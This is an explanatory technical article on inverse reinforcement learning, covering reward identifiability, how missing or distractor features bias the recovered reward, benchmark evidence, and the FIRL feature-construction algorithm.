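# Constructing Reward Features in Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and the Need for a Transition Model

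## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, such as the recorded steering and braking of a skilled driver. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for the situations the agent prefers. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

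One motive for inverse reinforcement learning is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both could drive, they did not feel able to specify the weights. The other motive is transfer. A small change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless, whereas a reward still specifies the goal. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this point back to Russell's original proposal.

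### The decision problem

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition model, also called the dynamics. The transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

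A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so that a discount factor near 1 describes a patient agent. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The closely related Q-function is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

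$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. With $R$ and $T$ in hand, standard algorithms can compute one.

In the inverse problem, the learner is given everything on the list except the reward $R$. Instead it gets demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an agent called the expert. Ramachandran and Amir included the transition model in their 2007 definition of the task, which is to find the reward "given the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert."

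### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward function on a large state space has far too many free values for a handful of demonstrations to settle. The usual remedy is to describe each state by a short list of features and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a driver the features might be "has just hit another car" and "is in the middle lane". Stack the feature values into a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per state and one column per feature, and the reward becomes

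$$R = \Phi w,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature. The columns of $\Phi$ are the feature basis, and the learner now needs only $w$.

This assumption has a convenient consequence. Since the reward is linear in the features, so is the return. Write $\phi(s)$ for the features of state $s$, and define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average:

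$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

The expected return of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a driver who never leaves the middle lane has a feature expectation of 10 for "is in the middle lane", and one who is there only every second step, starting with the first, has about 5.3. The driving affects the return only through these feature expectations.

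Suppose, then, that a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's. For any weights $w$ of length at most 1, the two returns differ by

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon.$$

The bound holds for every such $w$, including the true one, so the learner's policy does about as well as the expert's even though the true $w$ is unknown. To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. A mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations close to the expert's.

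The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee grows with the number of features, not the number of states. One of their tests used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, more than 16,000 states, which they divided into 64 square regions with one feature for each.

The result has two limits. First, it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the features miss part of it, Abbeel and Ng show that the learner's shortfall is on the order of the largest error that the best weighted sum leaves in any state, so the guarantee is useful only when that error is small. Second, the guarantee applies to the policy, and Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the loop may never recover the expert's actual reward. This hardly matters for imitation in the same environment, but feature expectations depend on the transition model, so a match in one environment does not guarantee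 a match in another. Using a reward in a different environment therefore requires working out which rewards the behaviour supports.

### When a reward makes the observed policy optimal

Ng and Russell answered that question exactly for finite MDPs in which the reward depends on the state alone. Let $P_a$ be the transition model for action $a$ written as a matrix, so that the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Suppose the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state, which costs no generality because one can relabel the actions separately in each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

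$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0,$$

where $R$ is the list of rewards, $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the main steps of the derivation. The current state's reward doesn't depend on the agent's next action, so it cancels when one compares actions. The comparison then depends only on the expected value of the next state, and $a_1$ is the best choice in every state exactly when $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ for every other $a$. The value of the expert's policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, and substituting this into the inequality gives the condition.

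The condition is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse matrix equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so each entry is the expected discounted number of times the expert visits one state after starting from another. Multiplying this matrix by $R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The difference $P_{a_1} - P_a$ is the change in the probability of reaching each next state when the expert takes $a_1$ rather than $a$. Each row of the condition therefore requires that, from the corresponding state, the expert cannot gain by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy.

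The transition matrices appear in both factors of the inequality, once for the immediate effect of an action and once for everything that follows, so demonstrations alone do not determine which rewards satisfy it. If an analyst has to estimate the matrices from recorded trajectories, any error in the estimates enters the inequality.

A small example shows that many different rewards can satisfy the condition. An agent in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay where it is or cross to the other. The expert always goes to B and stays there. The value of B is $R(B)/(1-\gamma)$ and the value of A is $R(A) + \gamma R(B)/(1-\gamma)$. The condition requires the value of B to be at least as large as the value of A, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this, as do 0 and 100, −7 and −6, and 0 and 0.

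### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's, so zero always solves the IRL problem as stated. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Komanduru and Honorio treat each row of the optimality condition as a point in space and classify problems by whether a plane through the origin can keep all the points on one side. Their classification includes a case in which only the zero reward satisfies the condition, but that case cannot arise. The rows of every transition matrix sum to one, so any constant reward satisfies the condition with equality and is as uninformative as zero. It is more useful to ask whether some reward makes the expert's actions strictly better than the alternatives.

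Rescaling is a second source of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The third source, potential shaping, is less obvious. Choose any function $h$ of the state, called a potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each transition:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

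Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-h(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. The optimal policies are therefore the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper of that name, gives the example of a bicycle agent that receives a reward of −1 for each step and 100 at its goal. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 1 in total, so without discounting the agent does better to go back and forth forever than to reach the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the added rewards become differences in a potential, the round trip earns −2 as it did originally, and the agent heads for the goal again.

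In the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. More changes are harmless when the transition model is fixed, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues them. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for reaching the first by 5 and lowering the reward for reaching the second by 5 leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged. The reward for impossible transitions can take any value. These changes can't be detected from the demonstrations, but they can matter a great deal in a new environment where the probabilities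 differ or the impossible transitions become possible.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) also point out, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that two reward functions may explain everything the expert did equally well but imply different actions in states the expert never visited. More demonstrations can reduce this ambiguity, but no number of them will determine the scale of an optimal agent's reward.

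The ambiguity also affects how researchers score a recovered reward. Comparing its numbers with the true ones makes little sense because rescaled versions are equally good. Arora and Doshi instead recommend computing the optimal policy for the learned reward and measuring how much less return it earns, under the true reward, than the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Many papers report this loss as the expected value difference.

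Ng and Russell added their own preferences to choose a single reward from those consistent with the expert's behaviour. Their linear program favours rewards that make the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards so that most states get zero. Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability distribution over rewards, which keeps the alternative explanations. A feature basis also reduces the set of possible rewards, because it excludes every reward the features can't express, including the true one if the features are wrong.

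### Two models of the demonstrator

Everything since the two rooms has assumed that the expert is exactly optimal, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest Q-value. People don't behave like that. A single slip in a demonstration can rule out the true reward, and a few inconsistent choices can leave only the uninformative rewards standing. The common alternative is a soft, or noisily optimal, behaviour model, in which better actions are more likely and no action has probability zero. In the version known as Boltzmann rationality,

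$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))},$$

where $Q^*$ is the Q-function of an optimal policy and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches exact optimality.

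The maximum causal entropy model, developed by Brian Ziebart, uses the same formula with a different Q-function. A Boltzmann agent evaluates each action as if it would choose perfectly from the next step on. A maximum-entropy agent instead maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising, and it counts future bonuses when it evaluates the present action. The model can also be derived from feature expectations, by selecting, among all policies that match the expert's, the one whose actions are most random given the states. Gleave and Toyer show that the Lagrange multipliers for this matching constraint are the weights $w$ of a linear reward. The learner finds them by repeatedly computing the maximum-entropy policy for the current weights and raising the weight of any feature that the expert accumulates more of than that policy does.

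A soft model removes some of the ambiguity. Under zero reward, it predicts random behaviour, so purposeful demonstrations are evidence against zero reward. The reward's scale can also be inferred if $\beta$ is known, because doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ and makes the agent more consistent. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, since shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterised the full set of rewards that lead to a given soft policy in a given environment.

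The soft model is still the standard. Gleave and Toyer called its maximum causal entropy version the most popular formulation of IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces a soft formulation to two routine supervised-learning tasks. The first trains a classifier to estimate the expert's policy, and the second uses a series of regressions to recover the reward from that policy.

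### The three inputs

Put the linear reward into Ng and Russell's condition and the assumptions behind a recovered reward sit side by side:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}\, \Phi w \ge 0.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ contains the features. In most early methods a person supplies them, while a smaller family of algorithms constructs new columns as it fits the weights. The matrices $P$ contain the transition model. The inequality sign encodes the behaviour model, here exact optimality; a soft model replaces the inequality with a probability for each action. The demonstrations determine which action is labelled $a_1$ in the states they cover, but the learned weights also depend on the features, the transition model and the behaviour model.

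## How the initial features limit what can be recovered

A feature basis is adequate if some weights give the expert's true reward, or a reward that differs from it only by positive rescaling and potential shaping. If no weights do this, more demonstrations won't help, because the true reward isn't among the candidates.

The features may omit a property that the reward depends on. If a household robot's features describe only its distance from the table and from a laptop, no weights can express a wish that it keep away from people. Even when the features include every relevant property, a weighted sum can fail because it adds their contributions separately, while the reward may depend on how they combine. With distractor features, the true reward can still be expressed by giving each distractor zero weight, but a long list of distractors allows many wrong rewards to fit a small set of demonstrations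 by chance.

### A driver who slows down for the police

Suppose a driver values speeding at +1 when no police are near and at −1 when they are, and values driving slowly at 0 in both cases. The learner has two features that are each 0 or 1, $f$ for "fast" and $p$ for "police near".

| Speed | Police near | True reward | $w_f f + w_p p$ | $f - 2fp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
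| slow | yes | 0 | $w_p$ | 0 |
| fast | no | 1 | $w_f$ | 1 |
| fast | yes | −1 | $w_f + w_p$ | −1 |

Under the weighted sum, the gain from speeding is $w_f$ on an empty road and $(w_f + w_p) - w_p = w_f$ near the police. The driver's actual gains are +1 and −1, and $w_f$ cannot equal both. Adding a constant to the sum doesn't help, because it cancels in the subtraction. A third feature, "fast and police near", which equals the product $fp$, solves the problem. With weights of 1 on "fast", 0 on "police near" and −2 on "fast and police near", the sum matches the driver's reward in all four cases.

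Without the conjunction, the reward a learner returns depends on its behaviour model. If the driver's speed has no effect on where the police turn up, each choice affects only the immediate reward. A learner that assumes exact optimality then needs $w_f \ge 0$ to explain speeding on empty roads and $w_f \le 0$ to explain slowing near the police. Only $w_f = 0$ satisfies both, and under that reward speed doesn't matter.

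A soft behaviour model produces a more definite but more misleading estimate. At $\beta = 1$ the driver speeds 73% of the time on empty roads and 27% of the time near the police. With only the two features, the predicted rate of speeding must be the same whether or not police are near, and maximum likelihood sets it to the average rate in the demonstrations. If police are near in 10% of the recorded choices, the average is 68% and the estimate of $w_f$ is about 0.78. If police are near half the time, the estimate is 0, and at 90% it is −0.78, although the driver's preferences are the same in all three cases. The weight on "police near" could take any value, since it adds the same amount to the reward for either speed.

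The estimate of 0.78 does little harm on the road where it was made. There, a car that always speeds earns 0.8 per decision under the true reward, compared with 0.9 for the best policy. On a road where police are nearby 90% of the time, the same car earns −0.8 and the best policy earns 0.1.

If the list contains a feature that tends to accompany the missing cause, the estimator attributes the cause's effect to that feature. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose the designer also supplies "fast in a built-up area", and that police are near in 80% of the choices recorded in built-up areas and never elsewhere. Maximum likelihood now gives "fast" a weight of 1 and "fast in a built-up area" a weight of about −1.57, though the driver doesn't care whether an area is built up. In a region where the police patrol motorways instead, a car following this reward would drive slowly through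 towns for no reason and speed past the patrols on the motorways.

### How much a missing feature can cost

Learners that match feature expectations have a similar problem. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much such a learner can lose when it sees only part of what the expert sees. Let the true weights $w^*$ have length 1, and let a matrix $A$ turn the true features into the ones the learner has. The teaching risk $\rho$ is the length of the part of $w^*$ that $A$ erases. If $A$ drops some features and keeps the rest, $\rho$ is the length of the vector of the dropped features' weights, which ranges from 0 if those weights are all zero to 1 if they are the only nonzero weights. Scaled to length 1, the speeding driver's weights of 1, 0 and −2 become 0.45, 0 and −0.89, so dropping the conjunction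 gives a teaching risk of 0.89.

Suppose the learner's feature expectations, as far as it can see them, lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The difference between their returns under the true reward then satisfies

$$|w^* \cdot \mu_E - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)| < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho \cdot \operatorname{diam} \mu(\Pi).$$

Here $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $A$, and $\operatorname{diam} \mu(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. Closer imitation reduces $\epsilon$ but does not change the term with $\rho$.

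Haug and colleagues illustrate the loss with a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The learner has one feature, which marks the middle cell. An optimal expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner that heads left and alternates between the first two cells passes through the middle equally often, so it matches the expert exactly on that feature but collects the lowest rewards. If the expert instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner can do while still matching the expert is less bad. An optimal demonstration therefore isn't necessarily the best one for a learner that lacks features.

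They also prove that whenever $\rho$ is above zero, the truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the trivial zero reward. The effect of a missing feature therefore looks like carelessness by the expert. Their proof assumes that the set of attainable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, but in a finite MDP the set has flat faces and corners. A policy at a corner stays optimal for a range of weights, so a missing feature with a small weight may not affect the behaviour.

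The bound describes the worst case, and typical losses are smaller. In tests on a 20 by 20 grid with 100 true features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random partial views of the features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was fairly large, especially with little discounting, because the agent then only needs to know where some distant reward is. With heavy discounting, it has to recognise the rewards nearby.

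### What statistical theory guarantees

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses two standard estimators for soft behaviour models, and covers the case in which no reward in the class explains the expert. Maximum-likelihood IRL chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. Min-max IRL chooses the reward that minimises the gap between the expert's return and the best policy's, where both returns include a bonus for randomising. The two estimators agree with unlimited data, and also with finite data if transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, chance variation in the recorded transitions makes the estimators differ, and maximum likelihood loses the convexity that makes min-max IRL easy to optimise.

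Their main result concerns min-max IRL with a linear reward. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectories to a policy's, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two have the same distribution. With $n$ demonstrated trajectories, and up to constant factors and a smaller term in $1/n^2$, the learned policy $\hat\pi_n$ satisfies

$$D(\pi_E, \hat\pi_n) \lesssim \min_{w} D(\pi_E, \pi_w) + \frac{C d_\star}{n},$$

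where $d_\star$ is an effective number of dimensions and $C$ depends on the noise in the behaviour model and the confidence required. Earlier guarantees typically shrank with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this is a substantial improvement. It also doesn't require the demonstrations to explore the whole environment. It does require that any change in the weights alter the behaviour, so in the driving example one would first have to drop the weight on "police near".

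The minimum on the right is the misfit, which is the mismatch that remains under the best weights in the basis. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner approaches this best fit quickly. Their companion bound on the weights measures distance from the best-fitting weights, which may not resemble the true reward. The analysis does not bound the misfit itself. For the speeding driver, the estimator converges quickly to 0.78.

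The misfit can be small even when the reward is wrong in some situations, because it is an average over the expert's own trajectories, and rare situations add little to it. In the driving example, the misfit is about 0.04 per decision when police are nearby 10% of the time, and 0.11 when they are nearby half the time. A situation that is rare in the expert's trajectories may be common in a new environment.

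Other recent theoretical papers use "misspecified" for different mismatches. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a misspecified expert follows a slightly different reward that is still in the learner's reward class. This definition covers a demonstrator who is a little mistaken about the task or noisier than the learner assumes, but not the speeding driver, whose reward the features cannot express. In the cases it covers, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows the expert's policy to be outside the learner's policy class but assumes that the true reward is in the reward class.

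### Tests with something withheld

*Abstract MDP 4* (2026), a benchmark from econirl, a Python package for estimating rewards from choices, is a clean test of a missing interaction between features. The environment has 24 states and three actions, with random transitions to four possible next states. The true reward gives two features weights of 1.0 and −0.8, and their product a weight of 2.5. The package's developers supplied the two features but withheld the product, then ran each estimator on three simulated datasets of 300 agents making 50 choices each.

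Nine of the ten linear estimators ended at a distance of 0.104 to 0.110 from the true choice probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. Following their rewards lost about 0.97 to 1.01 units of value in the original environment and about 0.9 after the developers changed the transitions. The tenth did worse. Although the estimators work in quite different ways, the nine results are close because they share the same faulty basis, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

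Four methods with a neural-network reward, or with a separate reward for each state and action, came within about 0.02 of the true choices and lost 0.03 to 0.04 units. A fifth method, GLADIUS, learned the choices well through a neural network (0.038) but then converted its result to weights on the two supplied features. This raised its loss to 1.16, higher than most of the purely linear methods. Summarising a flexible model as a few readable weights can therefore reintroduce the original error.

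The benchmark is limited to a single draw of the environment, and its developers made the interaction stronger than either feature alone so that the damage would show. Behavioural cloning, which copies choice frequencies and estimates no reward, matched the choices best, at 0.018, so a good match is weak evidence of a good reward. econirl also recomputed optimal policies in the changed environments only for linear rewards, so the benchmark does not show whether the flexible rewards transfer.

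Distractors can be much less harmful than a missing interaction. The method in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) trains an agent that must estimate another agent's reward to anticipate its behavior. It scored −131.84 with two irrelevant product features in the reward model and −130.92 with five, a difference within the reported spread. However, fixing the weights of the three features that varied least in the data at 1, 1 and 1, instead of the correct 8, 3 and 8, barely lowered the score, so a good score may be weak evidence that the estimated reward is correct. The test also used at most five distractors, which is a small number. The next section describes a simulated highway experiment with distractors.

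### Detecting that no candidate fits

A learner can at least try to detect that its basis is inadequate. Bayesian IRL by itself does not do this, since it spreads probability over the available rewards without testing whether all of them are wrong. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating the reliability parameter $\beta$ along with the weights, fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 so that $\beta$ alone sets the scale. If some reward in the basis explains the person's input, the estimate puts high probability on that reward with a high $\beta$. If even the best-fitting rewards need a low $\beta$, so that the person seems to act almost at random, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input.

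In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The reward features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which there was no feature, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

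Two further conditions exposed weaknesses in the method. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and for those the method returned "avoid the laptop" with high confidence. This is the same error as inferring that the driver dislikes built-up areas. In the second, participants kept the cup close to the table, which the features covered. The optimal path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the method treated single demonstrations as unreliable even though no feature was missing. Pooling all 12 demonstrations recovered the right weights.

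In a second experiment, another 12 people corrected the arm's path with single pushes. Estimates of $\beta$ were significantly higher when the push concerned a feature in the basis (p = 0.0017). In a third, with 12 participants, the robot updated its weights as people corrected it. Taking $\beta$ into account brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour when the corrections concerned a feature outside the basis (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when they concerned a feature in the basis. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, although they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. The method can help keep the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it can't add the missing feature to the basis.

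A low $\beta$ is hard to interpret because it may come from a missing feature or an inconsistent demonstrator. In the driving example, the true $\beta$ is 1, but holding the weight on "fast" at 1 gives an estimate of 0.78 when police are near 10% of the time. A slightly less consistent driver who ignored the police would produce the same estimate. The estimate falls far enough to raise suspicion only when police are common.

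*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much unrecorded information would make the behaviour look sensible. The method adds a hidden factor to the reward for each trajectory and uses the size of these factors to measure how much information the record may lack. Small factors justify more confidence in later uses of the data. The measure is meaningful only if the designer carefully restricts both the hidden factors and the reward class, because a sufficiently flexible reward could otherwise account for the missing information while the factors stayed small.

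### Would a very large basis be enough?

One way to address these limits is to supply every feature and combination anyone can think of, or to replace the list with a neural network that takes the raw state as input. With enough products of features in the basis, some weighted sum will fit the speeding driver. In econirl's test, the flexible methods learned the product that nobody had supplied, which supports this approach.

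A larger basis requires more data. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 190 pairs and more than a million complete combinations. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, a larger basis reduces the misfit but raises $d_\star$. When the basis is adequate and transitions are deterministic, the statistical error is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of trajectories, so ten times as many features require about ten times as many demonstrations for the same error.

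Distractors can match an expert's choices by chance. If an expert chose between two actions in each of ten independent situations, a distractor whose value in each situation is a coin flip matches all ten choices with probability 1 in 1,024. With ten such distractors, the chance that at least one matches is 1%, and with 1,000 it is 62%. Penalties on the number or size of the weights help only if the true explanation is the simpler one.

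In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tested a flexible reward model trained on few demonstrations. In three robot-arm tasks, the true reward depended equally on two features, one of which they withheld. One learner trained a neural network on the 27-number raw state and the known features. A person separately taught the other learner the missing feature, and it then learned only the weights. With up to ten demonstrations or teaching examples, the network's reward was further from the true one than the other learner's at every amount of data, and its error did not consistently fall as demonstrations increased. The researchers acknowledge that much more data might close the gap.

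These results are compatible with econirl's because the two tests differed in their data and in what they measured. The network had about 600 points in a continuous space, from ten demonstrations of about 61 states each, whereas econirl's estimators had 15,000 choices for 72 state-action pairs. Bobu and Wiggert's team compared rewards across the states the arm could reach, while econirl compared choices in the environment that produced the data.

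A small set of features can also outperform a more flexible reward if the features are the right ones. In econirl's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), the developers supplied the three features that made up the true reward, and every simulated agent started in the same corner of an 8 by 8 grid. The best linear estimators came within 0.0004 of the true choice probabilities. The method with a separate reward for each state and action was off by 0.051, and behavioural cloning by 0.13. The comparison isn't clean, because other linear methods did much worse, apparently for numerical reasons, and the developers judged that even the near-perfect match did not determine all three weights. Still, features let a learner apply what it saw in one cell to others, which a separate reward for every state does not. Such a reward also can't be transferred to an environment with different states.

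The choice of added features can matter as much as their number. Haug and colleagues gave a learner features one at a time from a pool of 70, always choosing the one that most reduced the teaching risk. The learner did consistently better than it did with randomly chosen features. However, this procedure needs a teacher who already knows the true weights, and in most applications nobody knows them.

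A very large basis also makes a missing property harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues point out that an expressive set of rewards can usually explain any single input fairly well, so the learner treats the effect of a missing property as slight noise until a large and varied set of inputs rules out every candidate reward. Nor can any model use information that its input lacks. If the recordings show the driver's speed but nothing about the police, a network of any size is fitted to the same averages that produced the weight of 0.78. An algorithm that constructs features can build "fast and police near" only if someone has supplied both components.

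## Building features and recovering the reward in alternation

A designer who has supplied "fast" and "police near" can get "fast and police near" into the feature basis in two ways. The first is feature selection, which starts from a large pool of candidate features and keeps the ones that seem to matter. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) does this for continuous control tasks. Its candidates are polynomials in the state variables, and it selects among them using the correlation between a trajectory's probability and its feature expectations. Polynomials are useful here because a policy that matches the expert's averages of $x$ and $x^2$ also matches the mean and variance of $x$.

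Feature construction instead builds a combination of properties when one is needed to explain the demonstrations, which avoids fitting a weight to every possible conjunction. If a conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each property, 20 yes-or-no properties give $3^{20}$ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that builds conjunctions of component features while it recovers the reward. Its inputs are demonstrations from an optimal policy, the whole decision problem except the reward, and a long list of component features, many of which may be irrelevant. FIRL alternates between two steps. An optimization step finds a reward that explains the demonstrations and stays as close as possible to the current features. A fitting step then replaces those features with new ones that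 fit the reward more closely.

At any moment, FIRL's constructed features divide the states into groups that don't overlap. Each feature is 1 for the states in its group and 0 elsewhere, so a weighted sum of the features gives every state in a group the same reward.

### The optimization step

Write $g(s)$ for the group that contains state $s$, and $\bar R_g$ for the average reward in group $g$. For a reward that depends on the state, the optimization step chooses a reward $R(s)$ and a value $V(s)$ for every state so as to minimise

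$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\big(R(s)-\bar R_{g(s)}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{g,h}c_{gh}\,\big|\bar R_g-\bar R_h\big|.$$

The first term measures how far the reward departs from the current features. It is zero when every state has its group's average reward. The second term has a very small weight $\lambda$ and draws the averages of similar groups together, so that the fitting step can merge them. The coefficient $c_{gh}$ is larger for groups whose definitions share more conditions.

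The constraints come in three kinds. For every state $s$ and action $a$ in the demonstrations,

$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

For every other action in a demonstrated state,

$$V(s)\ge R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\varepsilon.$$

For every action in a state that the demonstrations never reach,

$$V(s)\ge R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well. The transition model appears in all three constraints. The first two together encode the expert's optimality by requiring each demonstrated action to beat every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$. This margin rules out the all-zero reward. Its size doesn't matter, because doubling $\varepsilon$ only doubles the reward.

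Ng and Russell's matrix condition assumed that the analyst knows the expert's action in every state, so it did not need $V$ as a separate unknown. When recordings cover only some states, the analyst doesn't know the expert's policy in the others and so can't compute its value. FIRL therefore lets the solver choose $V$ and requires only that, in undemonstrated states, it be at least as high as the true optimal value.

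This shortcut is harmless when transitions are deterministic. A demonstrated action then leads to the next state in the recording, also a demonstrated state, so the equalities add up to the return the expert earns. The last state of a recording is an exception, unless the expert ends up somewhere it has already been. Alternative actions that leave the recorded path may be overvalued, but if a demonstrated action has a higher value than the overestimate, it also has a higher value than the true figure.

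The argument fails when transitions are random. A demonstrated action can lead to a state outside the recordings, and the solver may give that state an inflated value, which makes the demonstrated action look better than it is. Levine and his co-authors tested for this in gridworlds where each action had a 30% chance of moving the agent to some other neighbouring cell. Their rewards almost always made the demonstrations optimal.

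### Why the reward has to leave the basis

Most IRL methods keep the features fixed and allow some mismatch with the demonstrations. The learner that gave "fast" a weight of 0.78 did this, and its estimate doesn't show which situations it got wrong.

FIRL treats the demonstrations as fixed and accepts some mismatch between the reward and the features. If the current groups are too coarse to express a reward consistent with the demonstrations, the solver has to give different rewards to states in the same group, and the first term of the objective becomes positive. How far each state's reward departs from the features then shows which groups need splitting. A reward confined to the features could not show this, because it would be constant within each group.

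The drawback is that FIRL has to explain every recorded action with the reward, including accidental ones, and may build features for the accidents.

### The fitting step

The fitting step grows a regression tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that sorts states into groups with similar rewards. All the states start at the root. The algorithm tries each component feature as a test and picks the one that leaves the least variance in reward within the two resulting groups. It then splits each group in the same way. A group at the end of a branch is a leaf, and the tests on the way to a leaf form a conjunction, such as "fast, and police near, and not in the left lane". The leaves become the new features.

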